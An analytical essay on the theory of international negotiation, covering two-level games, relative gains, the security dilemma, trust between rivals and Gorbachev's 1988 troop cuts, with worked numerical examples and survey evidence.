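A diplomat has to satisfy people at home as well as the government across the table. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) compared this to playing on two game boards at once. He used "ratification" for any process by which people at home approve or carry out a deal, with or without a vote. The *win-set* is the set of all deals that would be ratified.

A large win-set makes agreement more likely because the two sides' win-sets are more likely to overlap. A small one can bring better terms because the negotiator can say truthfully that his own side would reject anything less. During the Panama Canal talks of the 1970s, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. But a small win-set can also make talks fail. Before the 1982 war over the Falkland Islands, one government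 or the other rejected several tentative agreements for domestic reasons.

Putnam's concept of ratification also applies outside democracies. Under the prevailing reading of Japan's constitution, the military had a special role in approving a naval treaty in 1930. Leaders can also work around their limits at home. *The Ratification Premium*, a study of arms control and American presidents, describes how even a president with a dovish reputation can do so, for instance by making deals with other political elites.

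Domestic politics also makes it hard to say what a state's interest is. At the 1978 Bonn economic summit, West Germany agreed to a spending programme that Chancellor Helmut Schmidt had publicly resisted. According to Putnam, Schmidt's position hid his interest. He privately favoured the programme and "let himself be pushed", because he could not easily have got it past the finance ministry and the banks without foreign pressure. Putnam argued that such internal divisions are normal, and that people should think of "the state" as a plural noun. He cited Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found that top decision-makers disagreed in half of the crises they examined.

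A position may be the only thing that several factions can agree on. One American official may support chip controls to slow China's army, another to protect a commercial lead, and a third to have something to trade away later. If a foreign diplomat asks them what interest the policy serves, he invites them to resume their argument in front of him.

Leaders may also fear the political consequences of backing down. In 1994, the political scientist James Fearon argued that a leader who makes a public threat in a crisis and then retreats will lose support at home, a loss he called an *audience cost*. The prospect of this loss can help the leader, because a rival has more reason to believe a threat that would be politically damaging to abandon, but it also makes compromise harder as a crisis goes on. Fearon expected democratic leaders to face larger audience costs than autocrats.

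Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, found hardly any sign of this effect in crises since 1945. Leaders usually avoided threats that would clearly bind them. Voters cared more about the policy itself than about whether the leader had kept his word, and autocratic rivals did not read democratic threats as the theory assumes. Audience costs played a secondary role in a few cases, where the public was already hawkish. These findings concern threats of force, and demands in negotiations may work differently. Still, they suggest that concern about chips in Congress and among voters binds a president more tightly than his own speeches about them.

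### The motive to misstate

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states fight when both lose something by fighting. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 points, and each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war. Whoever wins, the first state would lose 10 points from the fighting and the second would lose 20. The first therefore expects 40 points from a war and the second 30. Any peaceful division that gives the first state between 40 and 70 points is better for both than fighting.

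Suppose the first state doesn't know whether war would cost its rival 20 points or only 5. If it demands 55, the rival will accept in either case. If it demands 70, a rival that would lose 20 will accept and a rival that would lose 5 will fight. The first state does better on average by demanding 70 whenever it thinks the higher cost is more likely than not, so it may knowingly run a risk of war. It can't remove the risk by asking, because either kind of rival would say that war would cost it little.

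Fearon argued that states have private information and a motive to misrepresent it. Sometimes they can't reveal the truth even when doing so would help them. Before the war of 1904, Japan's leaders rated their chances against Russia far higher than the Russians did. They could not have proved this without revealing military plans that depended on surprise.

Fisher and Ury want negotiators to discuss their fears, but revealing fears can be risky for security rivals, just as revealing strengths can. A government that says it is afraid of losing access to a particular chip, or of an attack on its power grid, shows its rival where to apply pressure. The same openness is far less dangerous between a landlord and a tenant.

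### What a negotiator can learn from a position

A stated position is usually a deal the party would gladly accept, unless it chose the demand to make the other side refuse. The harm a retreat would do, and to whom, is a better clue to the worst deal the party would accept. A demand that a legislature has written into law, or that the army insists on, is harder to drop than one a minister made in an interview.

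A negotiator can also watch whether the other side gives up something valuable to protect a demand. A government that does so is much more likely to care about that demand. In the invented Sinai example, Israel could have faked its reaction to Egypt's two offers because it gave up nothing by reacting. Even when a government does make a sacrifice, the negotiator can't tell from the demand whether it comes from fear or ambition, since either motive can lead to the same words.

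Officials find it harder than outsiders to explain their government's interests to the other side. The other side may treat an official's explanation as an offer, and political opponents at home may treat it as a surrender. A retired general or a scholar can say "my government is probably afraid of this", and the government can disown the remark.

*Can Theory-Building in the Negotiation Field Contribute to Developments in Dispute Resolution* (Susskind, 2023) describes private meetings that informally tested this difference. Susskind and Fisher were among the scholars at Harvard, MIT and Tufts who invited people in the middle of hard negotiations to describe their problems in strict confidence. Many of the guests felt able to step back for the first time, because they did not have to worry about what their staff or their "back table", the people they answered to, might say. Almost all had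 little freedom in what they could offer, and they admitted that they had not looked for the interests beneath the other side's demands. Susskind is writing from memory, but his account suggests that Fisher was partly right about habit, since these guests had neglected a question they could have asked themselves in private.

Outsiders have more freedom than officials, but they lack the authority to promise anything. They may not know their government's real limit, and their government may use them to pass on a misleading message. The officials' superiors must still accept any idea the outsiders produce. Susskind's group came to believe that even a brilliant proposal would fail unless it came with a "victory speech" that the other side's negotiators could give at home.

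## When the interest itself is relative power

Fisher and Ury tell negotiators to ask why the other side wants what it demands. Between security rivals, the honest answer may be "to be stronger than you". Asking would then reveal no compatible interest behind the conflicting demands. This objection to principled negotiation comes from realism, the school of international relations theory that holds that states compete for power because no government stands above them to protect them.

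### Why a rival's gains matter

John Mearsheimer's *Reckless States and Realism* (2009) summarizes the theory of Kenneth Waltz, the American scholar who gave modern realism its standard form. Waltz assumed that states have no higher authority above them and that they want above all to survive. He deduced that they will aim to be somewhat more powerful than their potential rivals, because that gives them the best chance of survival, though no guarantee. Mearsheimer, also a realist, believes that great powers go further and seek as much power as they can get.

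Waltz thought fear was enough to make states care about relative power. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he wrote that insecure states with a chance to cooperate must ask not only whether both will gain but "Who will gain more?" If one state gets two-thirds of the benefit, it may use its larger share to damage or destroy the other. Better listening would not remove this problem. Two governments that understood each other perfectly might learn only that each intends to stay ahead, and although both might be safe, only one can be ahead.

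Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, argues that the contrast is not useful because dividing any good is already a relative matter. His example is the 1993 agreement in which China and India reaffirmed the existing line on their disputed border. Whatever goodwill followed, China kept what it held and India got less than it wanted. Miller is right about distributive bargaining, but the realists are also concerned with states that mind a rival's gain even when their own stays the same. The seller in the car sale is different, because she wants a high price only for the money and would have no reason to object if a family member gave the buyer $1,000 on the same day.

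Realism's main opponents in the 1980s were liberal institutionalists such as Robert Keohane, who thought that states mostly want to do well for themselves and that the main obstacle to cooperation is the fear of cheating. International organisations can reduce that fear by keeping records and carrying out inspections. Joseph Grieco replied in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that this misunderstood the realist argument, because a partner can keep every promise and still gain too much. In the Sinai, for example, the multinational force's inspectors could check whether Egypt's tanks stayed near the canal, but no inspection could stop Egypt from growing stronger on the income from the oil wells it had recovered.

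### Grieco's formula

Grieco expressed the concern in a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain from a deal, and W is its rival's gain. k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between the two gains, and U is the deal's value to the state after it accounts for that gap. A state with k = 0 cares only about its own gain, so U = V.

Suppose that both states would gain from the deal, and that U is zero without one. The state then accepts any deal that makes U positive, which requires:

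1. V − k(W − V) > 0
2. V(1 + k) > kW
3. V/W > k/(1 + k)

The state therefore compares its gain with its rival's and refuses if the ratio is too low. When k = 1, its own gain must be more than half of its rival's. The table applies this to two states, A and B, that both have k = 1:

| Deal | U for A | U for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gains 6, B gains 4 | 6 − (4 − 6) = 8 | 4 − (6 − 4) = 2 | Both accept |
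| A gains 8, B gains 3 | 8 − (3 − 8) = 13 | 3 − (8 − 3) = −2 | B refuses |
| A gains 7, B gains 4 | 7 − (4 − 7) = 10 | 4 − (7 − 4) = 1 | Both accept |

B refuses 3 units that it could have had without giving anything up, which would be foolish if it cared only about its own gain. A can save the deal by giving B one unit of its own gain. This raises B's gain by one and shrinks the gap between them by two, so the deal improves by three for B. A still prefers this deal to no deal.

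The car seller's reservation point was fixed at $8,000, whatever the car was worth to the buyer, but B's rises with A's gain. B will accept anything above 2 units if A gains 4, but needs more than 4 if A gains 8. Telling B how much the deal will benefit both sides may therefore make B less willing to sign it.

A higher k narrows the range of divisions that both states will accept. The table assumes that they have the same k and can divide the total gain in any proportion:

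| k | Own gain must exceed this fraction of the rival's | Shares of the total that both states accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Any division that leaves both with something |
| 1 | 1/2 | From 33% to 67% each |
| 3 | 3/4 | From 43% to 57% each |
| 9 | 9/10 | From 47% to 53% each |

Both states will always accept some division of the benefits, however high k (the weight each gives to the gap in gains relative to its own gain) rises, because an equal division leaves no gap and each state counts only its own gain. Even two states that care nine times as much about the gap as about their own gains can agree to split the benefits evenly.

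The range closes only if a state gives its own absolute gain no weight, so that U = V − W. Two such states are in a zero-sum contest, because whatever A counts as a gain is an equal loss for B. An equal division leaves both at zero, so neither has a reason to sign, and principled negotiation cannot help them on the terms of the deal. Grieco's formula instead describes states that value absolute gains and also care about the gap.

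In the Sinai example, the invented scores gave Egypt 30 points more from the trade than from a compromise, and Israel 20 more. Israel would still prefer the trade as long as its k is below 2, so a concern about relative gains could have spoiled the trade only if it was strong.

### Bargaining over the gap

If the gap in gains is the only obstacle, negotiators can treat it as one more interest and look for ways to close it. They can add a payment, as A did, or a second issue on which B gains more. Grieco's argument therefore leaves a good deal of room for Fisher and Ury's third rule, which tells the parties to invent options. There is less room when gains are hard to divide. If A could not split off a single unit, for instance because its extra gain was a naval base, B would refuse the deal and neither would gain anything.

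Negotiators also have to measure the gains. With k = 9, each state needs at least 47% of the total, so an error of a few percentage points in either side's estimate can make a fair deal look unacceptable. Two governments that disagree about what a technology will be worth in ten years may both insist that the other is getting the better deal.

Equal gains can still change the ratio of power between two states. Suppose A starts with 200 units of power and B with 100, and a deal gives each of them 10. The gap stays at 100 units, but A goes from having 2.0 times B's power to about 1.9 times. To keep the ratio at 2.0, A would have to get about 13.3 of the 20 units and B about 6.7. A can call this proportional division fair because it preserves the existing balance, and B can call the equal division fair because it treats both alike. With k = 1, B would see no gain in the proportional division,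 because A's gain would be twice its own. Fisher and Ury's fourth rule is to use an objective criterion, but here the parties disagree about which criterion to use. Governments do sometimes settle this, as the naval powers did in 1922 when they fixed the ratios between their fleets of large warships.

A government also has a motive to exaggerate its concern about the gap. Suppose A and B are dividing 11 units and B's k is really 1, so B would accept anything above about 3.7 units. If B persuades A that its k is 9, A will think B needs more than 5.2. The same problem arises with reservation points in the car sale.

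A can get some clues about k from the circumstances. Grieco expected k to be higher when the partner is a long-standing enemy, when the deal concerns security, when the state's power is declining, and when a state can easily turn the gains into military or political power. By these tests, two great powers that see each other as the main threat will have a high k for weapons and a much lower one for student exchanges, for example. He thought k was above zero even between friends, because a friend today may be an enemy later.

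In the formula, a state also benefits from being ahead, although Grieco thought that states mainly fear falling behind. This doesn't change which of the deals above a state accepts, because the state with the larger gain accepts either way, but it does affect how hard that state will fight to keep a lead.

### When gains can become force

Grieco's formula assumes that states care about the gap in gains. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), by the political scientist Robert Powell, models what produces that concern. In the model, two states care only about how much they themselves end up with. They choose how freely to trade, and either can later attack the other, with a better chance of winning if it has gained more from trade. If war is too destructive to be worth fighting, both can live with unequal gains. Otherwise, the state that gained less may lose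 more in a war, or by giving way to a threat of war, than it earned from trade.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. A and B each hold half of a territory worth 100 points, and each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war. A trade deal would give A 8 points and B 3. Suppose that each point of the gap adds one percentage point to A's chance of winning, so the deal raises it to 55%. On average A would then win 55 points of territory by fighting, minus the cost of the war. If that is more than the 50 points A already holds, B has to give up some territory to keep the peace:

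| Cost of war to A | A's expected result from war | Territory B must give up | B's result from the trade deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0 | 3 − 0 = 3 |
| 3 | 52 | 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| 1 | 54 | 4 | 3 − 4 = −1 |

When war would cost A 10 points, A can't credibly threaten it, so B keeps everything it gained from the deal. When war would cost A only 1 point, B does better to refuse the deal because A could use the gap against it. B has no interest in being stronger than A in any of the three cases.

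Fisher and Ury's method is more useful here than under Grieco's formula. When the other side objects to the gap, a negotiator can ask how it thinks the gap would be used and look for terms that prevent that use. The Sinai treaty's limits on tanks prevented such a use, and Israel could then tolerate a division that gave Egypt all the land.

Powell's argument also suggests that nuclear powers should worry less about each other's gains, since either would lose far more in an all-out war than it could win. That seems right for most trade. It is less convincing for gains that would change how much each side would lose in a war, such as a weapon that could destroy the other side's missiles before launch, or where a war might stay limited, as in a fight over an island that neither side's cities depend on.

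Military spending can also make war look more attractive. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), Fearon modelled states that are unsure whether others want their territory. A state that arms to deter an attack must keep paying for its arms, so the existing peace is worth less to it. Its neighbours then have more reason to fear that it will prefer to fight, and more reason to arm themselves. Two rivals could therefore grow more sensitive to each other's gains even if neither became more ambitious.

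Grieco replied to Powell in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), a published exchange between the two of them and the political scientist Duncan Snidal. He found Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other important reasons for sensitivity to relative gains. Some are easy to think of. A state that comes to depend on a richer partner for money or technology may have to give way on other issues, even without any threat of war. Officials who expect their state to be weaker in twenty years may also distrust today's estimate of what war would cost.

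### Whether other states change the calculation

Snidal argued in 1991 that concern about relative gains does less to block cooperation as the number of states grows. A state that falls slightly behind its partner in a deal also moves ahead of every state outside the deal.

The deal that gave A 8 units and B 3 illustrates this. Suppose B compares itself equally with every other state, so that the gap in Grieco's formula is the average of its gaps with them. With k = 1 and no other states, B refuses, because U = 3 − 5 = −2. Now add a third state, C, that gains nothing. B ends up 5 units behind A and 3 ahead of C, for an average gap of 1, so U = 3 − 1 = 2 and B accepts. With three states like C, B would be ahead on average and would accept the deal however high k was.

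If only two of n states share in the deal, the acceptance condition becomes V/W > k/((1 + k)(n − 1)). With five states, B requires a ratio only a quarter as large as with two.

The calculation assumes that B cares about all the others equally. If B puts 90% of the weight on A and 10% on C, the gap is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 3 = 4.2, so U is −1.2 and B refuses again. This is closer to the situation of two great powers that each see the other as the only serious threat and care little about moving ahead of a smaller state such as Belgium. Grieco complained in the joint exchange that Snidal's assumptions allowed him to avoid the realist arguments instead of confronting them. The complaint is fair for a contest between two dominant states, though Snidal's argument may well describe trade among many middling ones.

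A shared worry about other states can still help two dominant rivals cooperate. In 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges most of its members never to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty protected the lead that both had over almost every other state, whatever it did to the balance between the two.

### Evidence from voters

The models show what follows if a state cares about its rival's gains, but not how much anyone cares. In most of the experiments, researchers ask members of the public about trade. The results are relevant to governments that need approval at home, as Putnam's work on ratification explains.

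Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,170 Americans in October 2013 and resurveyed 2,350 of them in December. Each respondent read about a trade policy under consideration and rated it on a four-point scale. In one version the United States gained jobs and its trading partner lost them, in another the reverse happened, and in the third both gained jobs.

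Respondents cared a great deal about American jobs. Support was 69% higher when the United States gained, and only 22% were in favour when one American would lose a job and 1,000 people abroad would gain one. But neither result shows a concern about relative gains, because a person who cares only about American jobs (k = 0) would give the same answers.

The better test compares the two versions in which the United States gained equally. Average support was 2.78 in one and 2.74 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On average, Americans didn't seem to mind whether their partner gained or lost.

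The average combined two groups with opposite preferences. People who scored above the median on a scale of "social dominance orientation", which measures how much someone favours a hierarchy of groups, preferred the policy that hurt the partner, while those below the median preferred the policy that helped both countries. Respondents who had said months earlier that trade helps one country and hurts the other also preferred to see the partner lose. Exactly half the sample had said that trade helped partner countries and hurt American employment, and 11% had said that it helped both.

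Mutz and Kim link this preference to an Eastern European folk tale. God offers a peasant, Vladimir, anything he wishes, on condition that his neighbour Ivan gets twice as much. Vladimir asks God to take out one of his eyes. If each eye counts as one unit, Grieco's formula gives U = −1 − k(−2 + 1) = k − 1, so Vladimir's wish makes sense to anyone with a k above 1. Besides refusals of unequal deals, the formula therefore predicts that a government with a high enough k will accept losses to impose larger ones on its rival. Export controls could be read this way.

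Yeung and Quek (2022), in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, thought that this experiment mixed two motives. When the partner loses jobs, the United States gains relative to it, but Americans also harm foreigners. If some respondents like the relative gain and others dislike the harm, the two effects could cancel out. So they varied how much the partner gained, while both countries still gained.

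They recruited 1,733 Americans online in August 2018, during the trade war with China. Some read a proposal to remove limits on imports, which would make citizens of both countries better off. Half of this group also read that the other country's citizens would gain significantly more than Americans. The partner was either China or an unnamed "Country X". Others read a proposal to impose limits, which would benefit Americans and hurt the partner's citizens, and half of these read that the partner's losses would be larger than the American gains. Respondents rated their support from 0 to 6:

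| Proposal | Partner | Support without the added sentence | Support with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove limits (both gain); added: partner gains more | China | 4.40 | 3.69 | −0.71 |
| Remove limits (both gain); added: partner gains more | Country X | 4.89 | 4.59 | −0.29 |
| Impose limits (partner loses); added: partner loses more than the US gains | China | 3.39 | 2.82 | −0.57 |
| Impose limits (partner loses); added: partner loses more than the US gains | Country X | 3.38 | 2.58 | −0.80 |

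A larger gain for the partner reduced support, and the drop was more than twice as large for China as for Country X, where it might be due to chance. Nationalists reacted especially strongly to China's larger gain. But respondents who learned that China would gain more still supported the policy on average (3.69, above the midpoint of 3). In terms of Grieco's formula, the average respondent behaved as if k were positive but moderate. The experiment can't be used to estimate k because respondents read only that the gains would be "significantly greater".

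In the lower half of the table, support fell as China's loss grew, which goes against the formula. A larger loss for China widens the gap in America's favour, so a person who cares about relative gains should like the policy more. In their written explanations, these respondents were 16 percentage points more likely to mention the welfare of others, often because they didn't want anyone to suffer. Many people seem to dislike being overtaken without wanting to push the other side down.

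In two earlier experiments that Yeung and Quek review, researchers varied the partner's identity. David Rousseau asked students at four American universities and, separately, members of the public in Virginia about an agreement that would bring small gains to the United States and major gains to another country. More of them supported it when the other country was Russia or Canada than when it was China or Japan. Richard Herrmann, Philip Tetlock and Matthew Diascro varied who gained more, whether the partner was an ally or an enemy, and whether it was rich or poor. Support for trade restrictions was strongest when the United States lost ground to a rich, hostile partner. That fits Powell's account, since a rich enemy is best able to turn its gains into military force.

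All these experiments used American respondents, so they provide little evidence of how Chinese citizens would respond to a larger American gain. Yeung and Quek call for tests in other countries. The questions were also about trade and the welfare of citizens, whereas an official judging a missile deal faces a larger danger and knows more about it. The respondents' moderate k therefore probably understates concern about relative gains in security talks.

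### Evidence from governments

Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield found in 1993 that free trade was more common within military alliances than across them, as we would expect if governments feared enriching a possible enemy. But allies may also trade freely for other reasons, such as similar political systems, so the pattern is not conclusive evidence of that fear.

Michael Mastanduno studied America's shift towards protectionism in the late 1980s, when Washington was worried about Japanese industry. He found "clear signs of relative gains-seeking behavior" in how the government made policy. Japan was an ally that hosted American troops, and war between the two was hardly conceivable, so the case supports Grieco's view that governments can worry about relative gains even when force is not at issue. Grieco's own main evidence was also about allies. In a 1990 book on how the United States and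 the European Community applied new trade rules, he argued that the Europeans resisted some of the rules because they thought the Americans would gain more.

A government that cares nothing for its rival's gains may still reject an unequal offer because it expects a better one, and its negotiators may well say that they are worried about the balance of power. Researchers who infer motives from refusals have to rule out this simpler explanation. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon pointed out that governments which expect to deal with each other for a long time can enforce an agreement more easily, because each can punish later cheating. They also have more reason to hold out for better terms, because they will have to live with the terms for longer.

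## Telling fear from ambition behind a rival's demands

A government that insists on staying militarily ahead of its rival may be afraid of an attack, or it may want to be able to launch one. Fisher and Ury's method suits the frightened government, because negotiators can look for another way to remove its fear, as the limits on Egyptian tanks did for Israel. An ambitious government has a motive to misstate its interests, so it may make the same demand and claim the same fear. A deal that meets the demand may then help it attack.

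Watching what a government does may not reveal whether it acts from fear or ambition either. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, describes the French leaders of 1799, who wanted no new conquests and hoped only to keep what the Revolution had won. They believed this required attacking the coalition against them, so their neighbours faced an invasion anyway. Britain also expanded to protect India. The statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every five years or so he found a new region that Britain had to guard because it supposedly protected the gateways to India, and that the gateways kept getting further away.

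Both cases involve the *security dilemma*, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. A householder can put bars on his windows without threatening his neighbours, but a country that builds a navy to protect its shipping can also use it to raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. In a passage that the NonZero Newsletter quotes, Jervis wrote that states trying to defend themselves get "too much and too little". They get too much because they gain the ability to attack, and too little because their neighbours arm in response.

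### Two ways to misjudge a rival

The passage comes from Jervis's 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, which contrasts two models of how governments blunder into war.

In the *spiral model*, both governments want only to keep what they have. One arms because it feels unsafe. It knows that its own aims are peaceful and assumes that its rival knows this too, so when the rival arms in reply, it concludes that the rival must be planning an attack. It then arms further, and the rival reasons in the same way. Firmness increases fear in this situation, and a conciliatory step could stop the spiral.

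Jervis found this reasoning in a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that created NATO. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that the treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the proverb that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them. If he was right, a Soviet objection to the treaty would show that the Soviet Union was planning an attack.

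In the *deterrence model*, one government wants to expand and watches to see who will resist. When its rivals give way on a small matter, it expects them to give way on a larger one, so concessions encourage it to demand more. British leaders in the 1930s, partly because of what they thought had caused the First World War, were inclined to believe that Hitler wanted only to correct limited grievances. Jervis judged that their policy would have suited a Germany content with its position, but that it "helped destroy Europe".

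According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, governments in both models adopt a policy in the false belief that it will make the other side comply. In some disputes either threats or concessions would work, and in others neither would. The notes add that often one will work while the other makes things worse, in which case a negotiator has to know which kind of rival they face.

The spiral model appeals to mediators because it makes conflict look like a misunderstanding, but a long and expensive rivalry doesn't prove that the two sides have misread each other. Jervis himself came to doubt that the model explains the Cold War, which had seemed an obvious example. In *Introduction*, Gavin recalls being stunned to realise that a later article by Jervis had argued that the security dilemma did not cause the Cold War.

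Many governments fit neither model neatly. In 1992 the political scientist Charles Glaser refined Jervis's account by separating greed, the wish to expand for reasons other than safety, from insecurity. A government can have both motives, in which case threats give it a second reason to expand, while concessions may make expansion easier. Glaser's distinction favours policies that protect a state without threatening its rival, because they deny the rival an opportunity to expand and give it less cause for fear.

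Negotiators can apply the same idea to concessions by choosing ones that are valuable to a frightened government and nearly useless to an ambitious one. In 1962 the Soviet Union put nuclear missiles in Cuba, probably both to protect the island from an American invasion and to improve its own position in the nuclear balance. President Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba if the missiles left. This was worth a great deal to a Soviet leader who feared for Cuba, and nothing to one who wanted missiles close to American cities. (Kennedy also agreed privately to remove American missiles from Turkey.)

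Britain and France learned Hitler's real aims from the Munich agreement of 1938, a concession that made those aims easier to achieve. It gave Germany the border region of Czechoslovakia, where most people spoke German and where the Czechs had built their fortifications. If Hitler had cared only about the German speakers, this would have satisfied him. But the agreement also left the rest of the country nearly defenceless, and he occupied Prague less than six months later.

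### When weapons reveal their purpose

Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is much milder under some conditions, such as when defending costs less than attacking. Suppose A spends an extra $100 million on arms, and each side can offset a dollar of the other's spending with 50 cents' worth of defences. B spends $50 million in response. If this makes A feel less safe, A spends $25 million, and the race dies out after the two have spent about $200 million in all. If it took $1.50 to offset each dollar, the steps would be $100 million, $150 million, $225 million and so on, until someone ran out of money or attacked.

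The other condition is whether outsiders can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If they can, a peaceful government can make itself safer without alarming its neighbours, and an aggressor has to show its intentions by buying something else. Jervis combined the two conditions:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and have reason to strike first. | The dilemma remains, but both sides may be able to feel safe. |
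| **Offensive and defensive weapons look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. States get some warning of it. | Doubly stable. |

Robert Jervis thought that in most periods of history the defence had the advantage, but states could not easily tell a rival's defensive preparations from offensive ones. European leaders before 1914 believed they were close to a more dangerous situation, in which the attacker also had the advantage, because they expected a quick war that the first side to move would win. In fact, trenches and machine guns favoured the defence. If the leaders had known how strong it was, they could have waited behind their own frontiers. A mistaken belief about military technology can therefore be as dangerous as the technology itself.

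Weapons are often hard to classify as offensive or defensive. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that a weapon was one or the other "according to which end of it you are looking at". Egypt could not have crossed the Suez Canal in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which look purely defensive. Fortifications can also serve ambition. According to Churchill, the German foreign minister said in 1936 that the countries of Central Europe would rethink their foreign policies once new German forts stopped France from coming to their aid.

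Jervis's best modern example was missiles on submarines. In 1978 they were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they were hard to use against the other side's submarines. Each superpower could therefore deploy more of them without weakening the other's ability to retaliate. But by 1990 the United States was deploying submarine missiles accurate enough to threaten buried silos. Negotiators who base an agreement on a difference between two kinds of weapon have to allow for the possibility that technical advances will remove it.

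### How much trust cooperation needs

Andrew Kydd, a political scientist, treated trust as a probability in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). To trust a rival, in his sense, is to believe that it would rather return cooperation than exploit it. The reasoning is easiest to follow in an *assurance game*, in which each side would like to cooperate if it could be sure that the other would too. Suppose these are A's payoffs:

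| | B cooperates | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 4 | 0 |
| A refuses | 3 | 2 |

A prefers joint cooperation (4) to exploiting B (3), so it has no ambition to take advantage of B. It fears cooperating alone, which gives it nothing. B may be trustworthy, with the same preferences as A, or expansionist, in which case it would rather exploit A than cooperate. Let t be the chance that B is trustworthy, and suppose that a trustworthy B cooperates and an expansionist B refuses.

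1. If A cooperates, it expects 4t + 0(1 − t) = 4t.
2. If A refuses, it expects 3t + 2(1 − t) = 2 + t.
3. Cooperating is better if 4t > 2 + t, which means t > 2/3.

At t = 60%, A expects 2.4 from cooperating and 2.6 from refusing, so it refuses even though it thinks B is probably trustworthy. If B is equally unsure about A, it refuses too. Each side then gets 2, when cooperation would have given each 4, and each has seen the other act as an expansionist would.

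Following the advice to discuss fears openly can make cooperation less likely. Jervis pointed out that a party who voices suspicion of the others gives them reason to expect that he will not cooperate, which makes them more likely to refuse too. A diplomat who says "we are afraid you will cheat" may be explaining an interest, but the other side can hear it as a warning.

Negotiators can also leave the level of trust alone and change the payoffs, so that cooperation needs less of it:

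| Change to A's payoffs | Chance that B is trustworthy must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Being exploited does less harm (0 becomes 1) | 50% |
| Exploiting B brings less (3 becomes 2) | 50% |
| Joint refusal is worse (2 becomes 1) | 50% |
| Joint cooperation is worth more (4 becomes 6) | 40% |

Strong defences or early warning can produce the first of these changes, and Fisher and Ury's search for mutual gains can produce the last. Breaking an agreement into small steps lowers the threshold much further. Suppose A and B split the deal into ten steps, each with a tenth of the payoffs, and each side stops cooperating as soon as the other refuses. If B exploits A on the first step, A loses only 0.2 compared with refusing from the start, and A needs only about a 10% chance that B is trustworthy to justify trying. Jervis thought peaceful states fought so seldom partly because most dealings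 between states were small. However, a patient expansionist can behave well for nine steps and cheat on the tenth, so the last step shouldn't be the one that matters most.

### Why a costly signal says more than a promise

Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that B is trustworthy, and B announces that it wants only security. If trustworthy governments always say this, and expansionist ones say it 95% of the time because they lose nothing by it and may benefit, A's estimate should rise to about 51%. Even an honest government has reason to exaggerate its goodwill when it needs the other side's cooperation, so its assurances sound much like a dishonest one's.

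A *costly signal* is an action that a government with hostile plans would be much less willing to take than a trustworthy one. If a trustworthy B would disband its tank divisions 80% of the time and an expansionist B 20% of the time, seeing B disband them raises A's estimate that B is trustworthy from 50% to 80%, well above the two-thirds threshold.

A sacrifice by B is a useful signal of trustworthiness only if it hurts an expansionist B more than a trustworthy one. Winning A's trust would raise a trustworthy B's payoff from 2 to 4, but it might raise an expansionist's from 2 to 5, because the expansionist would use that trust to exploit A. The expansionist would therefore give up more to win A's trust, so if B merely destroyed money, the gesture would reveal nothing or even suggest that B is expansionist. If disbanding its tanks lowers a trustworthy B's payoff by 1 point and an expansionist's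 by 4, because the expansionist needed them for its attack, only the trustworthy B gains by doing it. Kydd (2000) reached a related result in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*: trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation.

One signal is often not enough to convince a suspicious rival. If A starts with an estimate of only 20%, the disbanded tanks raise it to 50%, and B needs a second, equally informative step to bring it to 80%. B also has to be sure that A notices. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, model rivals who sometimes misread each other's actions. The rivals eventually cooperate if both see the same mistaken report, but they can become trapped in conflict if each has only its own private information. This supports using joint inspections,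 which give both governments the same report.

### Gorbachev's troop cuts

On 7 December 1988, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told the UN General Assembly that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops, about a tenth of the total, without asking for anything in return. He also announced major reductions in Eastern Europe and along the Chinese border (Gorbachev, 1988, *Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session (Excerpts)*). He promised to disband six tank divisions stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and to withdraw units that specialised in crossing rivers under fire. An army needs such units mainly to advance, so Western governments learned more from which units he chose to cut than from the number of soldiers.

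Western reactions were mixed. Declassified CIA estimates published by the National Security Archive show how much the speech surprised American officials. The archive also describes how reluctant the incoming George H. W. Bush administration was to meet Gorbachev even halfway. A week after the speech, the conservative Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* (1988) called the reductions "encouraging but vague" and noted that the Soviet bloc would keep substantial advantages in tanks, planes and artillery. Some of Bush's officials suspected a scheme to divide the United States from allies such as West Germany, according to the Center for History and New Media's *National Intelligence Council Memorandum, Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals*.

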